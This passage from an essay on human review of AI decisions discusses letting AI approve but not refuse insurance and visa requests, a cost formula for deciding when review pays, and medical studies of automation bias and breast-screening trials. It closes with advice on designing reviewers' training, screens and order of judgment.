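On the other side, Solove and Matsumi argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, go further and want fixed limits on high-stakes automation that would apply even when a person nominally consents. Huq is closer to them than the article's title suggests, and would keep machines out of morally charged judgments and decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict.

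The Flint example is persuasive partly because a pipe is either defective or it isn't. Refusing surgery is less clear-cut, and the patient is owed an explanation. It's hard to defend having a person check whether two dates are six months apart if AI does it more accurately. But there are good reasons to have a person decide on refusals, even if she makes somewhat more mistakes than AI would. The insurer should measure how many more, because patients bear the consequences of its choice.

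### Letting AI approve but not refuse

A common compromise is one-way authority, under which AI may approve a request but only a person may refuse it. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lets the WISeR companies use AI alone to approve requests but not to refuse them. Colorado's new law allows AI to speed up approvals on similar terms. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) finds that the state laws it reviewed all allow insurers to use AI as an aid but not as the sole basis for refusing care. Some private companies have adopted the idea on their own. The insurer Lemonade, for example, states that it never uses AI to decline claims automatically.

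Canada's immigration department, IRCC, uses a tool with one-way authority to process applications for visitor records, which let people extend a stay. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool approves eligibility in routine cases, sends the rest to officers, and never refuses an application or recommends a refusal. An officer does the security checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility.

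Automating approvals is attractive because most requests deserve to be approved. Mello and colleagues recommend automating approval of the clearly allowable requests, which would cut delays and leave medical reviewers more time for complex cases. A person should approve any request the software wrongly holds back, and a wrongly approved request usually loses the organisation some money.

Wrongful approvals can also do serious harm. A bank that lends someone too much may ruin them financially, and an insurer that pays for pointless surgery helps expose the patient to its risks. CMS cites a 2019 study of Medicare claims, which estimated that treatment by providers later prosecuted for fraud or abuse contributed to as many as 6,700 premature deaths. Better checks on approvals might have prevented some of these deaths, but the estimate covers all the care these providers gave, not only the care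 an insurer should have refused.

One-way authority works worst when the budget is fixed, because approving one person then means refusing another. Nowak's aid model "never rejects anyone" and only builds a queue for human reviewers. A household near the bottom of that queue may get nothing if the money runs out before they reach it.

Leaving a case for a person also has drawbacks. The applicant waits longer, and the reviewer may take the referral as a sign that the software found something wrong. IRCC tries to counter this by pointing out that officers approve most of the cases the tool passes to them. Refused applicants often can't tell whether automated sorting was used on their case, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Nebraska law bars insurers from using AI as the sole basis for delaying or modifying care, as well as for refusing it, according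 to the AMA, the main US doctors' association.

One-way authority also doesn't guarantee that the human refusals are sound. Although clinicians had to review each refusal, CMS wrote to four of the six WISeR companies between January and March 2026 about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of refusals that it questioned, Hanson reports. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued to obtain records about the pilot. Cohen (2026) writes in the group's own account, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, that the records show widespread delays and reports of harm to patients. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* puts the approval rate in Texas at about 62 percent on first submission and 84 percent after review. Some of the difference probably comes from doctors supplying documents they had left out.

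An organisation that lets AI approve should therefore limit what the AI can approve, by cost or by risk to the person. It should also check some approvals in full, because otherwise nobody would have much reason to look at them again. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) describes such a check, in which officers fully review a certain percentage of the applications that the system found eligible.

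How much of the work AI should complete can differ within one company. In Germany, Allianz processed 49.7 percent of its pet insurance claims in 2025 without human involvement, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. But *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Nemo, Allianz's system for busy periods after storms, in which a claims professional confirms every payout.

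### When review is worth its cost

For steps where accuracy is the only concern, an organisation can estimate whether human review is worthwhile. It needs six quantities:

- *p*, the AI's error rate
- *r*, the share of its errors that the reviewer catches
- *L*, the loss from an error
- *c*, the cost of reviewing one case
- *w*, the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overturns
- *K*, the loss from wrongly overturning a correct output

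Without review, the average loss per case is *p*·*L*. With review, the organisation pays *c* every time. It still suffers the errors that the reviewer misses, which cost *p*·(1 − *r*)·*L* on average, and it adds the errors she introduces, which cost (1 − *p*)·*w*·*K*. Review is worthwhile if this total is smaller than *p*·*L*. Subtracting *p*·(1 − *r*)·*L* from both sides gives the review condition:

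*p*·*r*·*L* > *c* + (1 − *p*)·*w*·*K*

The left side is the loss that review prevents, and the right side is what review costs, including the damage it does.

Suppose the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, an error costs $5,000 and a review costs $12. Suppose also that the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors but wrongly overturns 1 percent of correct outputs, at a loss of $500 each. Review then prevents 0.02 × 0.6 × $5,000 = $60 of loss per case. Including the wrongly overturned outputs, it costs $12 + 0.98 × 0.01 × $500 = $16.90, so it saves a net $43.10 per case.

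If she catches only 10 percent, her review prevents $10 in losses but costs $16.90, so the organisation would do better without it. The break-even point is a catch rate of about 17 percent. Solove and Matsumi note that people often perform badly when reviewing algorithmic output, so an organisation should measure the catch rate rather than assume it will be high enough.

More accurate AI weakens the argument for review even if the reviewer is good. If the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and the other figures stay the same, review stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below about 0.57 percent, or one case in 177.

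The result also depends on whose losses *L* includes. If *L* is $300, the price of a wrongly approved scan, review prevents an average of only $3.60 in losses per case, which is a good argument for letting AI approve scans by itself. But an insurer might also set *L* at $300 for a wrongful refusal by counting only what it spends on handling an appeal, when *L* should also include the patient's pain and lost wages.

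US courts use a similar comparison, the Learned Hand formula, to decide whether someone was negligent. A person is negligent if they skip a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Htin argues that the burden of overseeing AI approaches infinity when the reviewer has no means of checking the output. In the review condition, the same problem appears as a catch rate near zero, which hiring more reviewers won't raise.

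The formula uses averages, so it doesn't distinguish errors scattered at random from errors that all fall on the patients of one clinic whose letters the software can't read. It assumes a fixed catch rate, although a reviewer who sees fewer errors may become less alert. It also leaves out what the insurer can learn from review. One reviewer who finds one missed letter might lead the insurer to repair a fault affecting thousands of files, which could justify much more review than the formula suggests, especially in the first months. Finally, it doesn't account for accountability, legitimacy or the right to contest. If one of those is the reason for having a person decide, failing the review condition is a reason to improve her working conditions rather than remove her.

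### Passing difficult cases to a person

Reviewing every case or none is wasteful if the organisation can tell which cases the AI is likely to get wrong. In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the rest to a person. Raising the threshold reduces errors among the cases the model handles but gives people more work. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of oversight "handover", because a person takes over where the AI reaches the limit of its competence. They consider it less demanding than asking people to detect errors in finished output, though the person still needs enough awareness of the case to take over safely.

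Suppose an insurer has 1,000 cases with the figures above, so the AI makes 20 errors. If 16 of them are among the 200 cases where the model is least confident, its error rate is 8 percent there and 0.5 percent in the other 800. Reviewing one of the 200 prevents an average of $240 of loss and costs about $16.60. Reviewing one of the 800 prevents an average of $15 and costs about $17. The insurer should review only the 200, which saves slightly more money than reviewing everything and gives its reviewers five times as long for each file.

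Learning to defer takes the person's abilities into account as well. Developers train the system on cases where they know the right answer, the model's answer and the human's answer, so that it learns to hand a case to the person when the person is likely to do better. A model that is 70 percent sure about a blurred scan should keep the case if nurses get such scans right 60 percent of the time. It should hand over a case it is 95 percent sure about if nurses are almost never wrong on that type and the extra accuracy is worth their time. The data is hard to get because few organisations know how often their staff are right, and that rate changes as staff come and go.

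Both methods fail if the model is confident when it's wrong. A language model that guesses when a document is missing, for example, will keep cases it should have passed to a person.

A buyer who looks only at a model's overall ability could overlook its failure to detect missing documents. The insurer should test each model on old files with a key document removed, and count how often the model flags the missing document.

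Software can report high confidence even when it has missed part of a file, such as a scanned physiotherapy letter it never read. Fixed escalation rules, which pass a case to a person when it meets a stated condition, can cover some of these gaps. For example, a rule could send a person any file with a page the software couldn't read.

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes a method in which a person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. It doesn't rely on the model's confidence, and at least one human has approved every outcome. Across six datasets, it performed better than human-only methods at lower cost. It still requires a full human judgment for every case, so it suits difficult decisions better than routine ones, and it can't catch an error that the first person and the AI both make.

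### The spinal fusion request, step by step

An insurer can now fill in all seven steps of the spinal fusion request. This assumes the state allows AI to approve care but lets only clinicians refuse it. The AI gives a page reference for every fact, and it may approve the request only when the records plainly state that the patient had six months of physiotherapy and that it failed.

When the AI can't approve a request, it sends the clinician the organised file and the checklist but no proposed refusal. The checklist is meant to save time, but the clinician must read the underlying records before she refuses, so the insurer has to budget for that reading. Mello and colleagues would also withhold any AI summary in complex cases.

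| Decision step | What AI does | What a person does | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving the file | Completes it | Takes any file with unreadable pages, and audits a sample of the rest | Errors are easy to reverse if someone notices |
| Extracting facts | Drafts, with page references | Reads the records before any refusal | Confirming a fact is cheap, but finding a missing one means reading the file |
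| Comparing facts with coverage criteria | Completes fixed rules, such as counting months | Judges whether physiotherapy failed, if the records leave doubt | Some criteria need judgment |
| Proposing an outcome | Proposes approval or a request for more evidence | Forms her own view of every other case | A proposed refusal could settle the outcome |
| Deciding | Approves clear requests | Decides the rest, and fully reviews a sample of approvals | A wrongful refusal harms the patient, and a wrongful approval can too |
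| Notifying | Sends approvals and drafts refusal letters | The clinician who refused corrects and signs the letter | The insurer owes the patient reasons from someone answerable |
| Hearing an appeal | Organises the new evidence | A clinician who took no part in the refusal decides | The patient has a right to contest |

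## What happens when people review AI output

The clinician in the spinal fusion example is there to catch what the software missed, but she may also reject something it got right. Her review makes decisions more accurate only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. Researchers have measured this in hundreds of experiments, and most of the evidence on trained professionals comes from medicine.

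These experiments make two comparisons. Augmentation means a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means the pair does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. If the law requires a doctor to decide, a hospital mainly needs to know whether the doctor does better with AI. An organisation that wants to add a reviewer to improve accuracy needs to know whether the pair does better than the AI alone, but many experiments never tested the AI alone.

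### Early doubts about human oversight

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that these policies rest on "an uninterrogated assumption" that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Wilson and colleagues quote Green's warning that the policies also let an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm by pointing to the human overseer.

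Green had already tested the assumption with Yiling Chen in 2019. They asked crowd workers to predict whether criminal defendants would get into trouble if released before trial, and showed some of them an algorithm's risk score. Participants who saw the score still predicted less accurately than the algorithm alone, and they couldn't tell when it was wrong. Seeing the scores also raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white ones. Crowd workers aren't judges, so we can infer little from the experiment about how accurate a court would be, but Gaube and colleagues cite it as evidence that oversight can itself introduce errors and bias.

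In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave radiologists chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. The history improved the diagnoses, but the AI's predictions didn't on average. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, and they treated its prediction as independent of their own view although both came largely from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can overcome these mistakes, it is usually best to give a case either to a radiologist or to the AI, rather than to a radiologist assisted by AI.

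*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence from this period, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. It reports results as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations. People with AI did much better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, which is what most organisations mean by human review.

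### What wrong suggestions do to experts

In one study, 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in 200 knee MRI scans, once with an AI's diagnosis and once without, with a two-week break in between. *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) reports that the AI raised the clinicians' average accuracy from 87.2 to 96.4 percent. The paper also attributes 45.5 percent of the errors made with AI to automation bias.

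The 45.5 percent is a share of the 290 errors clinicians made with AI, far fewer than the roughly 1,020 they made in 8,000 readings without it. In 132 of the 290, a clinician who had diagnosed the scan correctly without AI gave the same wrong diagnosis as the AI. Some of the 132 may be ordinary inconsistency, since people don't always read the same scan the same way twice. In about 60 other readings, clinicians went from a wrong answer to a right one even though the AI was wrong, so its diagnosis can hardly have been the reason they changed.

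Cases where the clinician and the AI would have disagreed are more useful for designing a review. Clinicians ended up with the right answer 97 percent of the time when only the AI was right, but they gave up the right answer about a quarter of the time when only they had it. In interviews afterwards, they denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they still think for themselves is a poor test.

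Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, found a much larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On mammograms with a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among the most experienced. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review, considers the experiment internally sound but warns against applying its figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

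Experience protected readers better in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the least experienced readers rated only 23 percent of the scans as unremarkable, compared with 63 percent without AI. The most experienced readers stayed at 63 percent. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so the study can't establish that experts are immune to automation bias, and the mammography results suggest they aren't.

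There is less evidence from outside medicine. In hiring, *Check the box!* found that the quality of people's decisions depended on how thoroughly they verified an AI's preselection of candidates. That fits the medical results, but an insurer or a bank would be guessing if it applied a catch rate from any of these studies to its own reviewers.

### Doctors advised by language models

Language models might be harder to review than image classifiers because they give fluent reasons for wrong answers as well as right ones. Early trials showed a different problem. Doctors gained little from using a model that performed well alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The median score was 76 percent for those with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent for those with only their usual reference sources.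 GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. One suggested explanation is that the physicians had little practice prompting the model, while the researchers had prepared their prompts carefully.

Training doesn't remove the risk of following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

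The physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's cases contained planted errors, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large. The physicians were free to ignore the recommendations, and the trial did not reward them for agreeing.

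The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals that did make this comparison. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided. In a follow-up trial with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, Qazi and colleagues (2026) again planted errors in three of six cases and found that cues about the advice's likely accuracy raised scores by 7.6 points (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*).

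A trial in real clinics, where doctors learn much about a patient that written cases leave out, was more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot that prepares consultations. To see whether doctors were simply adopting its assessments, the researchers checked whether a classifier could distinguish notes written with the chatbot's help from notes written without it. The classifier did little better than chance, and the notes showed no significant differences in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence about rare mistakes, because a few cases in which a doctor followed bad advice would barely change the overall pattern.

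### Comparisons with AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 meta-analysis for generative AI with almost entirely different studies. They found much the same pattern, even though AI has improved a great deal since the earlier experiments. Across 1,955 results from 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). Only 171 of the results came with a test of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35).

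AI agents found the papers, read them and extracted the numbers for *AutoAnalysis*, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Results also varied greatly between experiments, so the average poorly predicts the result in any particular workplace. Still, *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion from a largely separate body of research. In the 52 clinical studies it reviewed, AI could improve clinicians' performance, but clinicians and AI together rarely achieved the full benefit of combining their strengths.

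Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA* by Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla. They argue that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, having a physician correct its errors is likely to make care worse. They blame loss of skill and algorithm aversion, the tendency to override algorithmic advice even after learning that it is more accurate. They report that this aversion is strongest among highly trained experts.

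The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases, and that a few recent studies still found physicians matching or beating AI. Two of its four authors also have financial interests in medical AI. A bigger weakness is that the averages cover only the forms of review that researchers tested, so they don't rule out a better one.

Having a person sign off on a decision, then, doesn't by itself make it more accurate. An organisation that justifies human review on grounds of accuracy needs evidence from its own cases, including how the AI performs without review. The experiments have no bearing on the other reasons for having a person decide.

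### Why the results differ

The same kind of review can make answers much more accurate in one task and somewhat less accurate in another. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three tasks and median diagnostic scores for the fourth.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews, cited by Vaccaro and colleagues | 73 | 55 | 69 |
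| Identifying birds, cited by Vaccaro and colleagues | 73 | 81 | 90 |
| Finding torn knee ligaments, Wang and colleagues | 91 | 87 | 96 |
| Diagnosing written cases, Goh and colleagues | 92 | 74 | 76 |

The hotel and bird tasks come from a single study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for both. The main difference was how good people were at each task. Similarly, the 2024 meta-analysis found that combining people and AI helped when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46) and hurt when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

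Simple arithmetic may also explain some of it. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 percent of an AI's errors and overturns 3 percent of its correct answers. If the AI gets 200 cases in 1,000 wrong, she removes 60 errors and adds 24. If a better AI gets only 20 wrong, she removes 6 errors and adds about 29, so her review makes the results worse even though she works exactly as before.

The knee study doesn't fit the pattern. The AI was better than the average clinician, yet clinicians using it did better than either alone, probably because they and the AI made different mistakes. Clinicians working unaided were right on 77 percent of the readings the AI got wrong. They also saw each patient's medical history along with the scan, and such context improved diagnosis in the chest X-ray experiment.

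People and AI make different mistakes, but this helps only if people keep their own judgment after seeing the AI's. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study that pooled diagnoses from people and AI models. Adding even one AI model to a group of human diagnosticians substantially improved accuracy, because people often knew the answer when the AI failed, and vice versa. But the study combined the diagnoses statistically, so nobody had to decide whether to defer to the AI. By contrast, a clinician who reads only the AI's summary of a file misses whatever the AI missed.

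How often errors occur also affects how well people catch them. In a visual search experiment, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewing files isn't the same as searching images, but a reviewer who has approved 200 correct summaries in a row has similarly little reason to expect a fault in the next. Errors were common in the studies by Dratsch and colleagues, who made 30 percent of the later suggestions wrong, and Qazi and colleagues, who planted errors in half the cases. Errors are rarer in ordinary work, so reviewers there may miss a larger share of them than the participants in those two studies did.

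Most experiments also give people no chance to learn when the AI is reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only ten told participants the correct answer after each case. Those studies tended to report better joint results. When people received the AI's explanations but not the correct answers, the human and AI together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). When people received both, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), but uncertain enough that there may have been no benefit.

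No study in the reanalysis varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten studies might explain the difference. But the idea is plausible, and discouraging for insurance and hiring, where reviewers get little feedback. A radiologist may eventually learn whether a patient had cancer. An insurer's clinician who wrongly refuses to cover surgery usually learns of the mistake only if the patient appeals, and a recruiter almost never finds out how a rejected applicant would have done the job.

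### Breast screening and the division of work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI did the same task, and the person chose between the two answers. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis gave them separate parts of the work in advance, too few to draw a conclusion. By 2026, *AutoAnalysis* had enough studies to find that dividing the work was associated with better results than people achieved alone, and better results than the person or the AI achieved alone, whichever was better. This too is a correlation.

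The best evidence comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast screening programme with almost 106,000 women. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Those scoring 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those scoring 10 went to two (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). Because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, the software never cleared a woman by itself.

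Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group had 44 percent less reading to do and that the programme detected 29 percent more cancers. Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an improvement, because some would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

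The final results appeared in January 2026. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This is the 12 percent reduction in AusDoc's headline, but it was not statistically significant, with a confidence interval running from a 35 percent reduction to an 18 percent increase. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20 percent worse than standard screening, and they did.

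Screening with AI also caught a larger share of all cancers, 80.5 percent compared with 73.8 percent, a significant difference. Specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups, so the extra detection didn't come from flagging more healthy women. The trial can't show which part of the arrangement improved detection, because the AI both sorted the mammograms and helped radiologists detect suspicious areas. The trial also didn't compare the arrangement with AI alone.

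PRAIM, a German study of about 463,000 women at 12 screening sites, supports the same conclusion, though its design is weaker. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when radiologists used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, with a similar proportion of women called back for more tests. The software labelled some mammograms as normal. It also alerted radiologists when they had judged a mammogram unsuspicious but the software had rated it highly suspicious, so they formed a view of those mammograms before seeing the alert. But radiologists chose when to use the software, and although the researchers adjusted for known differences, the two groups of women may have differed in other ways.

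Together with MASAI, this is good evidence that dividing a task well between people and AI can save work without reducing accuracy, and can probably improve it. An insurer could apply the same principle by having software decide which refusals need a second clinician, without telling either clinician what to conclude. Proving that this worked would be harder for the insurer, because a missed cancer is usually discovered eventually, whereas nobody keeps a register of patients who should have had surgery.

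### Loss of skill

Almost all of these studies measured people over a few hours or days, or compared screening programmes as a whole. They don't show what happens to a reviewer's own skill after years of working with AI. If that skill declines, she becomes less able to catch errors, and a review process that passed its tests at launch can stop working even if the software hasn't changed.

The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can highlight possible growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied only colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics, comparing the three months before the clinics introduced such a tool with the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 percent to 22.4 percent. All the doctors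 were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

The *JAMA* essay overstates this finding by treating it as documented loss of skill. The study was observational, and after the clinics adopted the tool, they did not randomly assign patients to colonoscopies with or without AI, so the patients examined without it may have had fewer adenomas to find. Critics also pointed out that the clinics' total number of colonoscopies nearly doubled over the same period, and tired or hurried doctors find less. Three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The doctors may instead have become less attentive without the highlighting, which would be easier to reverse.

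Gradual loss of skill through lack of practice is still plausible. *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy* cites a review that treats it as a long-term risk, since reliance on AI gradually reduces the opportunities to use diagnostic skills. The danger may be greater for people who never acquire the skill. In both the mammography and the aneurysm experiments, the most experienced readers were best at resisting wrong suggestions, and they had probably gained most of that experience by reading scans without AI. A junior claims reviewer who has only corrected drafts may not develop the same resistance, however many files she reviews.

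## Setting up the review

An organisation that wants people to check an AI system's output has to decide who reviews it, what they see, when they see the AI's answer, how many people read each file and what they write down. Most choices that improve review take reviewers' time, so the number of reviewers limits all the other choices.

The *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) is the nearest thing to a regulator's checklist. Staff of the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, wrote it. It doesn't interpret the law or commit the Supervisor to a policy, so an organisation can't use it as proof of compliance. Drawing on earlier research, it lists four conditions for effective oversight. Reviewers need a means of intervening, enough information to evaluate the decision, the authority to override it, and intentions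 that fit the role.

### Who reviews

Competence in the subject is the easiest requirement to write down. A clinician who denies a request for spinal fusion should know how doctors treat back pain, and a medical licence alone doesn't guarantee that. Specialists are scarce and expensive, so an insurer may let general clinicians decide most requests and send specialists the ones that require their knowledge.

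Reviewers also need to know how this system fails. The TechDispatch recommends training them on real cases that the system got wrong, and cites research in which people who encountered failures during training later showed less automation bias. An insurer could use files in which its software missed a scanned letter. If the supplier won't provide information about failures, as Punzi and colleagues found with recruitment systems, the insurer will have to collect its own examples.

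The wording of a warning matters too. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute ran three experiments in a medical setting. People were less likely to adopt a biased AI's mistakes when the warning emphasised its risk of error rather than its accuracy. "Wrong in one file out of 20" is therefore a better label than "95 percent accurate". General training in how to avoid cognitive errors is less dependable. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes one trial in which such training reduced mental health professionals' diagnostic errors in written cases, and another in which it did not help medical students.

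Authority is harder to provide, because a reviewer can formally have it and still expect trouble for using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could override it, but according to the TechDispatch, some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, many staff issued automated debt notices to welfare recipients without proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume.

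Reviewers may also put their employer's interests first without being told to. The TechDispatch describes experiments by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. The professionals were no more likely to follow a fair AI's recommendations than an unfair one's, and they tended to favour the company's interests over fairness even when those interests were only implied.

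An insurer should therefore keep override counts, refusal rates and savings out of reviewers' pay and appraisals. Managers then lose an easy way to spot reviewers who override carelessly, so they will have to reread some of their files instead.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer should have the source documents beside the AI's draft, with a link from each factual claim to the passage that supports it. In a study cited by *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when it listed its sources, even though the model didn't explain how the sources supported the answer. But links don't ensure that reviewers check the claims. The 12 academic peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) checked citations selectively and generally considered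 them less important than other parts of a paper. Reviewers will probably use a link more if it opens to a highlighted sentence than if it opens a long file.

A link can't support a claim that something is missing, so the screen should list the pages the software couldn't read, and the reviewer should look at those first.

The screen should also show evidence against the draft. The TechDispatch cites aviation research in which people tended not to look for information that contradicted a computer's answer. Beside "physiotherapy criterion unmet", the software could list a referral to another clinic on page 61 and a bill from a physiotherapist on page 74. This gives the reviewer more to read, and it won't help with evidence the software overlooked.

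It may be safer to show findings without a recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes an online experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people chose between medical and police help for someone in a mental health crisis. Without AI, their choices were unbiased. Recommendations from a biased algorithm led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, but their choices stayed unbiased when the algorithm gave descriptive flags instead. For an insurer, a flag would be "no physiotherapy record found" and a recommendation would be "refuse".

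Explanations often make automation bias worse, though they seem an obvious remedy. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), explanations improved people's understanding of an AI system and their trust in it, but over-reliance also rose. The TechDispatch describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple, easily understood explanation.

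Explanations do help in some tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. By that test, a fact with a page number is a useful explanation, but "Low expected benefit, based on 14 factors" isn't, because the reviewer would have to redo the analysis to check it.

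### Who judges first

The reviewer can see the AI's answer before she forms a view, after she records one, or only if it differs from hers. Asking for her view first is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a suggestion.

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three forcing designs with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. The forcing designs made them decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to see it. In other versions, the suggestion appeared immediately with an explanation, or there was no AI.

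When the AI was wrong, participants picked the right ingredient 8 percent of the time with explanations, 27 percent with forcing and 49 percent with no AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to bad advice. Across all the questions, though, accuracy was about the same with forcing (57 percent) as with explanations (56 percent), so participants probably did slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. They also found the forcing designs more complex.

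Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations. The designs failed particularly with people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who also tended to benefit less in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues.

Professionals who judge a case before seeing the AI's findings stay more independent, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined X-rays of 40 dogs. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterwards. They took no longer than the others, but were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

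Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, ran a trial in which 70 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those who saw the AI's answer first scored 85 percent, and those who saw it second scored 82 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Physicians without AI scored 75 percent. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored significantly higher, by 8.9 percentage points.

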